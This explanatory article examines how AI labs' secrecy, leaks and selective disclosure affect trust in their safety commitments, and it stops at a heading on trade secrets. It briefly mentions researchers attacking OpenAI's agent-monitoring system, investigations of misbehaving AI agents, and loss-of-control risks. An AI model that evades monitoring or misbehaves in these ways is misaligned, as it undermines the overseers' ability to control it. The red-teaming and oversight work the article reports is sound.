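# How AI labs' secrecy and handling of leaks affect trust in their safety commitments

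## What do AI labs keep secret, and what have they promised about safety?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. All five have published promises about how they will test, secure and limit their models, but they keep confidential much of what an outsider would need to check those promises. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gave its conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

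### What the labs withhold

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about how it will test, secure, limit or report on its models. Some of the information labs withhold would show whether they had kept such a promise, while the rest would mostly help a competitor or a thief.

Of the things labs keep secret, internal test results matter most. Labs typically promise to add precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability, so outsiders who can't see the results can't tell whether the precautions are due. Even people who see them can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public data, including a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed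 the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders also need to hear about incidents in which a model or safeguard failed, since failures are the most direct test of a promise that safeguards work. An announcement alone may not be enough. In July 2026, METR set out the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might require.

Pay and job terms in staff contracts are mostly a private matter, but outsiders need to know whether a lab uses non-disparagement agreements and how far they reach. In these agreements, a person promises not to criticise a company, which can silence the people best placed to notice a broken promise. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked labs' promises, once listed a ban on these agreements among the good commitments that no lab had yet made. The proposed ban allowed exceptions for dangerous information and for trade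 secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Labs use new models internally before releasing them to the public. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that labs should test for dangerous capabilities before this internal use becomes widespread, because a thief could steal the model or an insider could misuse it. METR accepted that labs need not share everything about such models, because openness sometimes weakens security. Outsiders need assurance that the lab has tested and secured the model, but they don't need to know its launch date. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved learn about a non-public model, including which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename.

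A lab's compute, the computing power it owns and spends on training, is a commercial secret that also bears on at least one safety promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires heavier precautions if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if the automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, a lab in a normal year uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Double the rate means two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81. A lab could also see a jump from buying far more chips, without any automation of research, so anyone checking Anthropic's conclusion would want the compute figures.

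Anthropic lists training methods among the things it redacts from its risk reports. Outsiders can usually test a finished model without knowing its training methods or data, but they need some of that information to check a promise about training itself. For example, Anthropic plans to search its development records for training processes or data that conflict with its "constitution", the public document that describes how its models should behave. Nobody outside the company can confirm the result without seeing some of those records.

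The remaining secret is model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. Some labs, including Meta and OpenAI, have published the weights of some models, but a lab that has promised to guard its weights must keep them secret to keep that promise. Outsiders need evidence about the lab's security to check whether it is doing so, but a full description of the controls would help an attacker. As a compromise, a plan from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) still displays on its policy page describes the controls in general terms. For example, several people must authorise access to the weights, and the company plants fake weights to catch intruders.

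### What the labs have promised

The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, published policies that state which model capabilities trigger which precautions. One is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company confirmed in May 2026 was still the foundation of its approach. The framework has two main capability levels. A "High" model would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model would open a route to harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release.

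METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. The results for the five labs above, as of December 2025, are as follows.

| Lab | Risks covered | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version since replaced) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations; automated AI research | Yes | Yes |
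| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Yes | No |

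The promises behind a "yes" in the table vary in strength, most clearly in Anthropic's case. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate the steps it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also publishes goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", against which it will publicly grade itself, and it has promised some further measures if competitors do the same. AI Lab Watch had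 recommended such conditional promises for steps that would be burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone. These promises are reasonable, but they are harder to break, so a lab's record of keeping them is weaker evidence of its trustworthiness.

Labs have also made voluntary pledges to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each pledging to publish a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR found twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate document explaining how its practices match the law's requirements, and says its older framework includes practices that go beyond them.

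AI labs have also promised to publish test results. Anthropic currently promises to put Risk Reports online "with some redactions". Each report is to cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

A lab that promises to publish safety information still controls what it discloses, so a promise to admit independent evaluators, outside organisations that examine its models or safety claims, adds a check. Anthropic promises that once its models reach the threshold for automated research, at least one expert, candid and disinterested outside party will review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has had the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer. OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access.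 In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### How secrets get out

The word "leak" is best kept for cases in which a person deliberately releases confidential information without the lab's permission, although news coverage tends to use it for any escape of such information. In March 2023, for example, someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. An accidental exposure is the lab's own mistake, as when Anthropic released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In an outside theft, an intruder takes the information, and labs are not the only targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys,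 a credential for using AI models. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. OpenAI insiders did this in 2024 when they complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about the company's agreements with its staff. If an employee reports a danger by sending a regulator a confidential test result without permission, that is both a leak and whistleblowing, and calling it only a leak omits the reason for it.

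A voluntary disclosure is one the lab itself decides to publish. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Publishing unwelcome news so fast counts in a lab's favour, but the lab still chose what to include, and outsiders cannot see what it chose to leave out on other occasions.

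### Trust in what, and by whom?

A lab that hides a bad test result damages trust differently from one that carelessly exposes its own code, because hiding the result is dishonest and better engineering would not fix that.

The standard account of the difference comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is the important part, because people may cooperate with a company they do not trust at all if a strong regulator can catch and punish every lapse. Predictability is not enough either, since nobody will bring bad news to a manager who predictably punishes people for it.

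Trustworthiness is a quality of the party that wants to be trusted. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is specific to a field, so a lab may be excellent at training models and poor at securing them. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People judge it by past consistency, credible reports from others and whether deeds match words. The model describes trust between two specific parties within an organisation, so it fits the relationship between a company and the public less well.

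Two of these qualities matter most for safety promises. Trust in a lab's competence is the belief that it can do what it promised, and trust in its integrity is the belief that it intends to do so and tells the truth about it. Benevolence is harder to use here, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a company's goodwill from its commercial interest, and a lab can keep its word without goodwill. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of goodwill.

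Anthropic's record raises questions about both competence and integrity. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Those were failures of competence, and admitting them is mild evidence of integrity. Whether Anthropic showed integrity in rewriting its pause commitment in 2026 is more contested. The company gave its reasons openly and says it always meant the policy to change with experience. Someone who had relied on the original promise could fairly answer that it was worth less than it appeared if the lab could rewrite it once it became hard to keep.

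In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls more trust a "stupid aim", giving the example of the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She argues that people should trust only the trustworthy, judging in each case whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Anyone who wants to be trusted therefore has to supply usable evidence. In a lecture published online by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill also said that people don't need trust where they have guarantees or proofs. Each redaction removes some possible proof, so readers have to rely a little more on trust.

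O'Neill observed that when sensible people are asked whether they trust a profession, they ask what they would be trusting it to do. Different groups trust AI labs to do different things. The public would bear the harm if a dangerous model escaped control, and sees only what labs publish or others reveal. Regulators can demand documents where the law lets them, so they need less trust. Evaluators see far more than the public but have to trust that the lab has not withheld awkward evidence. Customers rely on a lab to build a product that works and to look after their data, and they may have good reason to do so but no reason to believe its safety reports. Investors depend on honest accounts of risk, but they also profit when the lab keeps valuable methods from its rivals.

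Staff know the most about what happens inside a lab, but those who speak up could lose their jobs if the lab breaks its promise not to punish them. Anthropic's revised policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, posted in March 2026, bars retaliation, adds reporting channels and lets employees inquire informally before they accuse anyone.

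## When is a lab's silence a reason to doubt its promises?

Someone who cannot see a lab's test results still knows that the lab chose not to publish them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a sensible buyer should assume the worst when a seller keeps quiet. AI labs meet those conditions only in part. Publishing can hurt a lab, and sometimes everyone else, so honest labs keep secrets too. How much doubt a lab's silence deserves depends mostly on how often an honest lab would have stayed silent in the same position.

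### Why silence can point to the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Since vagueness gains the seller nothing, even a monopolist with a poor product does best by disclosing its true quality.

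CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how the same reasoning works with several sellers. The seller with the best news discloses it, so the audience learns that no silent seller has the best news. The seller with the next best news now gains by disclosing too, and so on until every seller has disclosed. Economists call this "unravelling".

Suppose five labs test how often their safeguards block dangerous requests, and the results are 99%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 40%. If nobody publishes, customers who know roughly how such tests turn out will assume each lab blocks about 79%, the average. The top three labs did better than that, so they publish. Customers now assume the two silent labs average 55%, so the lab at 70% publishes as well. Only the lab at 40% has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer from its silence that it did worst.

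Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the salesman could equally be a regulated firm and the buyer its regulator, which is closer to an AI lab's position.

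This argument rests on strong assumptions: disclosure is free, the audience can check it, and the audience knows that the seller has the information. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody outside an AI lab can do. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a silent lab never ran a test or ran it and disliked the result, so a lab can stay silent about a bad result without giving it away. A promise to run the test removes most of this protection, because failing to run it would break the promise.

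### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that a company loses nothing by disclosing information. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises his result, which is that a manager sets a threshold, discloses information better than the threshold and withholds information worse than it. The threshold exists because disclosure causes losses, which in an AI lab's case may fall on the lab or the public.

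In a simplified model, the quality of a lab's safety work is x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the lab knows x at first. A lab that publishes proves its quality to the audience but loses an amount c by doing so, so it ends up with x − c. The audience values every silent lab at the average quality of silent labs.

If labs with quality below some cutoff t stay silent, their average quality is t/2. A lab exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing, which yields t − c, or by staying silent, which yields t/2. Setting these equal gives t = 2c, so labs with quality below 2c stay silent and labs above it publish.

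| Cost of disclosure (c) | Cutoff (2c) | Labs that stay silent | Audience's estimate of a silent lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | None, except a lab at exactly 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | The bottom 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | All of them | 0.5 |

When the cost is zero, the model gives Grossman's result. When it is 0.2, a lab of quality 0.39 would end up with 0.19 by publishing and 0.2 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though it is much better than the worst lab. Silence still lowers the audience's estimate of a lab from 0.5, the average of all labs, to 0.2. When the cost is 0.5, even a perfect lab gains nothing by publishing, since it would get 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by publishing and 0.5 by staying silent. Every lab therefore stays silent, and the audience learns nothing from the silence.

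*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports from Verrecchia's work that, in general, the threshold rises with the cost, as in the table, and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. A lab that withholds a clear numerical result should therefore attract more suspicion than one that withholds an ambiguous early finding.

In these models, the firm bears the cost of disclosure. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A training method that rivals would copy fits this definition well. Instructions for getting around a model's safeguards fit it less well, because most of the harm from publishing them would fall on other people. A conscientious lab would count all of that harm, so it might keep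 more secrets than a lab that cared only about profit, which would count little of it.

Outsiders usually cannot see how much a lab would lose by publishing, which gives labs a reason to exaggerate the loss. Suppose the true loss is 0.2, but the audience believes it is 0.5 and therefore thinks no worse of a silent lab. A lab of quality x then publishes only if x − 0.2 is more than 0.5, so every lab with quality below 0.7 stays silent. These labs have an average quality of 0.35, but the audience values them at 0.5. A mediocre lab therefore benefits from claiming that publication would be dangerous, as long as the audience believes the claim.

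### How far should silence lower belief?

Whether a lab keeps a promise is more a yes-or-no question than a matter of degree, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, applies directly. Suppose you are 60% confident that a lab keeps its promise to test its models properly, and you think promise-keepers withhold their results 30% of the time and promise-breakers 80% of the time. If the lab withholds its results, your confidence should fall to 36%.

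Out of 100 such labs, 60 would keep the promise and 40 would break it. The silent labs would include 18 of the 60 that keep it (30%) and 32 of the 40 that break it (80%). Since 18 of these 50 silent labs keep the promise, learning that a lab is silent should lower your confidence that it will keep its promise from 60% to 36%.

Now suppose that publication is riskier, so promise-keepers stay silent 70% of the time. There are then 42 silent promise-keepers and still 32 silent promise-breakers, so your belief that the lab keeps its promises should fall only to 42/74, or about 57%. If promise-keepers were silent 80% of the time, as often as promise-breakers, it should stay at 60%.

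This explains why the significance of a lab's silence depends on what it is withholding. Almost any lab that has promised to guard its model weights will refuse to publish them, so the refusal is no evidence against it. An honest lab could usually publish at least a summary of a safety test it had promised to run, so a missing summary is strong evidence against the lab. Publication, likewise, is evidence in a lab's favor. With the original figures, 42 of the 50 labs that publish are promise-keepers, so if a lab publishes, the probability that it keeps its promises rises to 84%.

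Repeated silences count as separate evidence only if the lab made a fresh decision each time. Two such silences, with the original figures, would bring belief down to about 17%. But if a lab withholds ten documents under one blanket policy, the tenth adds hardly any information beyond the first, and counting all ten separately would make the lab look far worse than the facts justify.

All the percentages here are guesses, because nobody has measured how often honest AI labs stay silent. They are still useful for identifying what people disagree about. A critic and a defender of the same lab may agree about everything it has withheld and disagree only about how often a lab with nothing to hide would withhold the same things.

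### Where the models fail

Unravelling works only for claims that someone can check. Grossman's example of an uncheckable claim is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The statement is easy to make but too vague to verify, because it is unclear what "best" means. A lab that calls its model "safe" without naming a test or a standard is making the same kind of claim. Other labs cannot refute it by publishing something better, and the lab can never clearly fail to meet it.

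Labs can also publish selectively. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts out of many, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. This works if the buyer knows how many facts there were. If a lab ran forty tests and published the ten most reassuring, readers who thought there were only ten would have no reason to discount the report.

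What companies publish fits selective disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored AI companies on how much they reveal, found that companies describe their safeguards in general terms but seldom share evidence that the safeguards work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well theirs worked. If unravelling worked well in this market, companies such as Meta and xAI would have had to do the same or accept that customers assumed the worst. The index cannot show whether the others had poor results, had no results or kept quiet for some other reason.

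Customers may not notice when information is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment where one player, the sender, chose whether to reveal private information to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But receivers were often not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders largely anticipated this, and withheld more when they expected receivers to be less suspicious.

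The effect can be large. In the example above, suppose disclosure is free but the audience ignores silence and still values silent labs at 0.5. Every lab below 0.5 then keeps quiet. Those labs are worth 0.25 on average, so the audience overrates them by a factor of two. The public gets little of the feedback that made players in the experiment more suspicious, because outsiders rarely learn what a withheld safety result contained, and the worst harms that labs warn about have not happened.

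Silence sometimes deserves less suspicion than the models imply. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes one exception, a firm that is unsure what its audience wants to hear. AI labs are often in this position. A test showing that a model is very good at hacking may alarm a regulator and impress an investor, so a lab may keep quiet without regarding the result as either good or bad. *No news is good news* describes another exception, in which companies face lawsuits for hiding bad news. When investors expect companies to disclose bad news, they treat silence as a good sign. An outsider could reason the same way about an AI lab, but only if hiding an incident would hurt the lab more than admitting it.

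### Cheap talk, costly signals and claims that outsiders can check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot verify. "We take safety seriously" is an example. It may be sincere, but a careless lab can publish the same sentence just as easily, so readers can't use it to tell careful labs from careless ones.

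A costly signal is an action that an untrustworthy party would find not worth imitating. In the classic example, from 1973, the economist Michael Spence treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. It works as a signal in his account because talented workers find education easier to get, so they get more of it.

Letting outsiders investigate and publish what they find is a better signal that a lab keeps its promises than high spending alone. A rich lab can fund a safety team whether or not it means to listen to it, but outside scrutiny does little harm to a lab that has kept its promises and could ruin one that has not.

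Grossman's argument about warranties is similar. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. A warranty against breakdown would cost a seller of bad cars more, so buyers should be suspicious of any seller who refuses to give one. Grossman stressed that buyers need only ask why a seller would offer less than a full warranty, whereas in Spence's theory they need to know from experience how warranties and quality go together across many sellers. Grossman's approach suits AI labs better, because there are few of them and nobody has good statistics on which kinds of promise they keep. A lab could agree in advance to a penalty if it released a model before finishing its promised tests. Warranties are less useful against a catastrophe, since the company might be unable to pay.

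In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), several of whom then worked at OpenAI, proposed replacing assurances that outsiders can't check with "verifiable claims". A verifiable claim is precise enough that it could turn out to be false, and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. The group compared AI developers with aircraft makers, whom passengers trust because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than because of publicity campaigns about safety.

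Their examples of typical claims by AI developers vary a great deal in precision. An inspector with access to the company's records could check the claim "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified," but almost any conduct could be said to satisfy a promise to act in line with society's interests. The group thought that claims about AI development were often too vague to assess with the limited information available.

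Their report made ten recommendations to close the gap. Some are institutional, such as hiring outside auditors, having teams attack systems to find weaknesses, paying people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Others concern software and hardware. For example, developers of safety-critical systems would keep audit trails, and at least one lab would measure in great detail the computing power a single project uses and report on whether other labs could do the same.

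The group also borrowed a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a lab might claim that no single employee can copy its model weights. The evidence might be access logs and the results of staged theft attempts. In the argument, the lab would explain why that evidence supports the claim, and would have to address gaps, such as an administrator who can edit the logs. An outsider who rejects the claim can then point to the step that fails.

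Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that others could misuse, but they saw a problem when those concerns give developers an incentive to evade scrutiny. They proposed giving privileged and secure access to the private material to outside auditors, who could report whether a developer's claims were accurate.

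In terms of the earlier example, an audit lowers the cost of disclosure. If publishing its security arrangements would cost a lab 0.5, outsiders should read nothing into its refusal. Showing the same documents to an auditor might cost only 0.2 or less, so refusing even that would be a reason to doubt the lab. The group acknowledged that some important claims are impossible to verify, that somebody has to pay for audits, and that auditors need others to hold them to account.

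### The safety case for secrecy

If a lab publishes a description of its defences that helps someone steal its model weights, it can repair the defences but cannot get the weights back. An honest lab should therefore be very reluctant to publish details of its security, even if that security is strong.

Details of a flaw can also help attackers before defenders have fixed it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a mathematical study of how to release powerful AI models, reviews earlier economic work on this problem. A software update protects only the users who install it, while the announcement lets attackers work backwards to the flaw. But secrecy delays attackers less as AI makes flaws easier to find. Once searching takes almost no effort, attackers will find the flaw with or without an announcement. Defenders' remaining advantage is having the newest AI model while attackers still use the previous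 generation. This weakens the case for hiding flaws and strengthens the case for giving defenders early access to new models.

Rivals may copy what a lab publishes, which can create safety problems as well as commercial ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a way to make models behave as intended. It also made chatbots far more useful and helped make AI labs profitable, which funded more powerful models. A lab with a similar method might reasonably fear that a less careful competitor would use it only to build a stronger product.

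Even a warning with no technical detail can speed up a race, because it suggests that the lab is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found proof of a dangerous ability in its own system. If the lab publishes the proof, defenders can take precautions, which lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival who reads the warning may think it is behind and rush to catch up, which raises the risk again. Advanced labs lose the most when rivals speed up, so in the model they stay silent more often than less advanced labs with the same evidence.

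In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with proof of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of the others. A public warning leads the rival to speed up 61% of the time. Ding then adds a confidential channel through which a lab can warn defenders without the rival knowing. With this channel, the chance that a public warning leads the rival to speed up drops to 8%, nearly a third of labs of both kinds report the danger, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as without it. Ding chose the inputs to illustrate the model, so the figures show how the mechanism works but don't measure its strength among real labs.

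The model also implies that a bigger reward for speaking up leads labs to issue more public warnings but makes the rival more likely to respond to each one. In the example, increasing the total value of reporting from 4 to 7 units raises the chance of a chase from 61% to 100%, and the warnings then increase the overall risk. Confidential reporting largely avoids this problem when the lab gets the same reward for either channel.

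Real cases are harder to interpret. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that one cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that labs respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

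Of these reasons for secrecy, fear of a race is the hardest for an outsider to assess, because a lab that wants to slow everyone down would withhold the same document as a lab that wants to keep its commercial lead.

OpenAI gave a narrow safety reason for withholding GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. When it announced the model in February 2019, it held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading or abusive material on a large scale. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months while it looked for misuse, and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Whether or not the original fear was reasonable, OpenAI had named a particular harm, watched for it and changed course.

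When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Readers could not tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI did publish many test results and a long account of the model's risks, and it said it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how much to disclose. Its silence about the training methods was weak evidence about its safety promises, since most competitors would have had the same commercial reasons to keep quiet. But it did show that a lab could cite safety when withholding information that it also wanted to hide from rivals.

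### Do labs hoard safety research?

Labs defend secrecy partly by saying it protects the public, but that defence looks weaker if they also withhold research that would make other companies' models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, calls it "safety hoarding" when a lab withholds important safety research for commercial gain.

The essay suggests several motives for silence. Corporate customers pay for reliability, so a lab may want to be the only one with a good method. It may expect stricter laws and want to be ready before its competitors. A lab that discovers an effective but expensive safeguard may want to keep it secret, since people would ask why the lab wasn't using it. Research that describes a serious problem without a solution can also be bad publicity.

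The evidence comes mostly from current and former staff, who do not all agree. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had not published most of its safety work and should publish more of it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company did publish most of its research on extreme risks, but that colleagues might face more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported meeting resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

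The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo could be meant to protect commercial methods, so it is not in itself evidence that the company withholds safety work. Former researchers also told the newspaper that the company had become cautious about papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than their rivals. That is more troubling, because it means withholding results for being unfavourable, regardless of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

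Two senior Anthropic researchers described their employer more favorably to the essay's author. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Both were describing their own company, and outsiders could not see what it had left unpublished.

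Much of this has innocent explanations. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper. Publishing a successful attack on a released model could help people misuse it. Some researchers also worry that models trained on published descriptions of AI misbehaviour may become more likely to misbehave. The essay concludes that such reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research, but it states this with much less confidence than its claim that labs kept some of this work to themselves.

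A lab's silence can do harm even when its reasons are innocent. Other labs may release models that the missing research would have made safer, and outside researchers may spend months repeating work the lab has already done. The commercial motive is also plausible, since people in another industry have admitted to it. The essay cites an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people at companies developing self-driving cars about their reluctance to share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an advantage.

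In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted a partial remedy when they signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From the public description, the agreement does not seem to cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. The essay also proposes that auditors under a confidentiality agreement examine a lab's unpublished safety research and certify that the lab shares the most important parts.

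A lab that never promised to share its safety research can hoard it without breaking a promise. But hoarding it shows a lack of goodwill towards the public, and makes the lab's other appeals to safety less believable, because the lab has treated safety as something to sell.

### Telling protective secrecy from self-serving secrecy

The most useful test is whether the lab will show the material to a vetted outsider. If the danger comes from making the material public, letting one trustworthy person read it under a confidentiality agreement avoids most of that danger. Each additional person with access to sensitive security details could still leak them, and a lab may reasonably reject a particular reviewer. But if a lab turns away every qualified reviewer, there are few ways left to explain its silence as a precaution against harm.

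The terms of the review also matter, because people can't draw conclusions from a lab's silence unless they notice it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which assessors work inside a lab and control what their report says, while the lab has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. Another possible term would let the lab block publication of the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. The public would not learn what the assessors found, but it would know that the lab had stopped them from publishing it.

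Silence is also a reason for doubt when a lab withholds bad news more readily than good. A rule against publishing details of biological weapons tests should apply whether the model passed or failed. If a lab publishes exact scores when they are reassuring and a vague summary when they are not, the danger of publishing details is a poor explanation for the vagueness. A lab can make its consistency easy to judge by deciding what it will publish before it sees the results.

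A well-regarded lab might leave out a minor success because announcing it could make the lab look worse. The omission would make its reporting look more even-handed than it was. Harbaugh and To (2005) found that senders with only modest good news have the strongest incentive to announce it, so an announcement can make the sender look worse, and people with high reputations may prefer to say nothing. The study tested this by checking whether academics used titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

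Outsiders can compare good and bad news only if they have some idea of what the lab left out. Ding suggests requiring labs to file confidential logs of their evaluations with an oversight body or an outside evaluator, who could compare the logs with the warnings the labs chose to publish. An auditor with such a log could report, for example, that a lab had run forty tests and published ten, and say whether the ten were typical, without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.

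The stated reason should also fit the particular thing withheld. A fear of helping thieves can justify hiding how a security system works, but not hiding whether anyone has tested it. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report because the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason fits data about research methods much better than it would fit a bare statement of whether the company had crossed one of its own thresholds. A protective reason also usually stops applying at some point. A lab can publish the details of a software flaw once users have installed the fix, just as OpenAI could publish GPT-2 once it was satisfied about the risk of misuse. If a lab keeps information secret long after the danger has passed, it needs a new reason.

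Finally, outsiders can consider what a lab gives up by keeping a secret. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, which makes its safety explanation more believable than if the secrecy had only saved it money or embarrassment. But the restriction also advertised how powerful the model was, so Anthropic may have lost little overall. A clearer case would be a lab that withheld news of a success that would have pleased its investors, then let an auditor confirm that it had.

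## What can a lab lawfully withhold when safety is at stake?

In the United States and the European Union, a company may keep almost anything to itself unless a law requires disclosure, so an AI lab can stay silent about a test without claiming trade-secret protection. It needs that protection when someone takes the information, or when a disclosure law applies and the lab wants to leave something out. Disclosure laws for AI safety are new. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All three let labs keep trade secrets from the public, so how much the public learns depends heavily on what counts as a trade secret and who checks the labs' claims.

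### What counts as a trade secret

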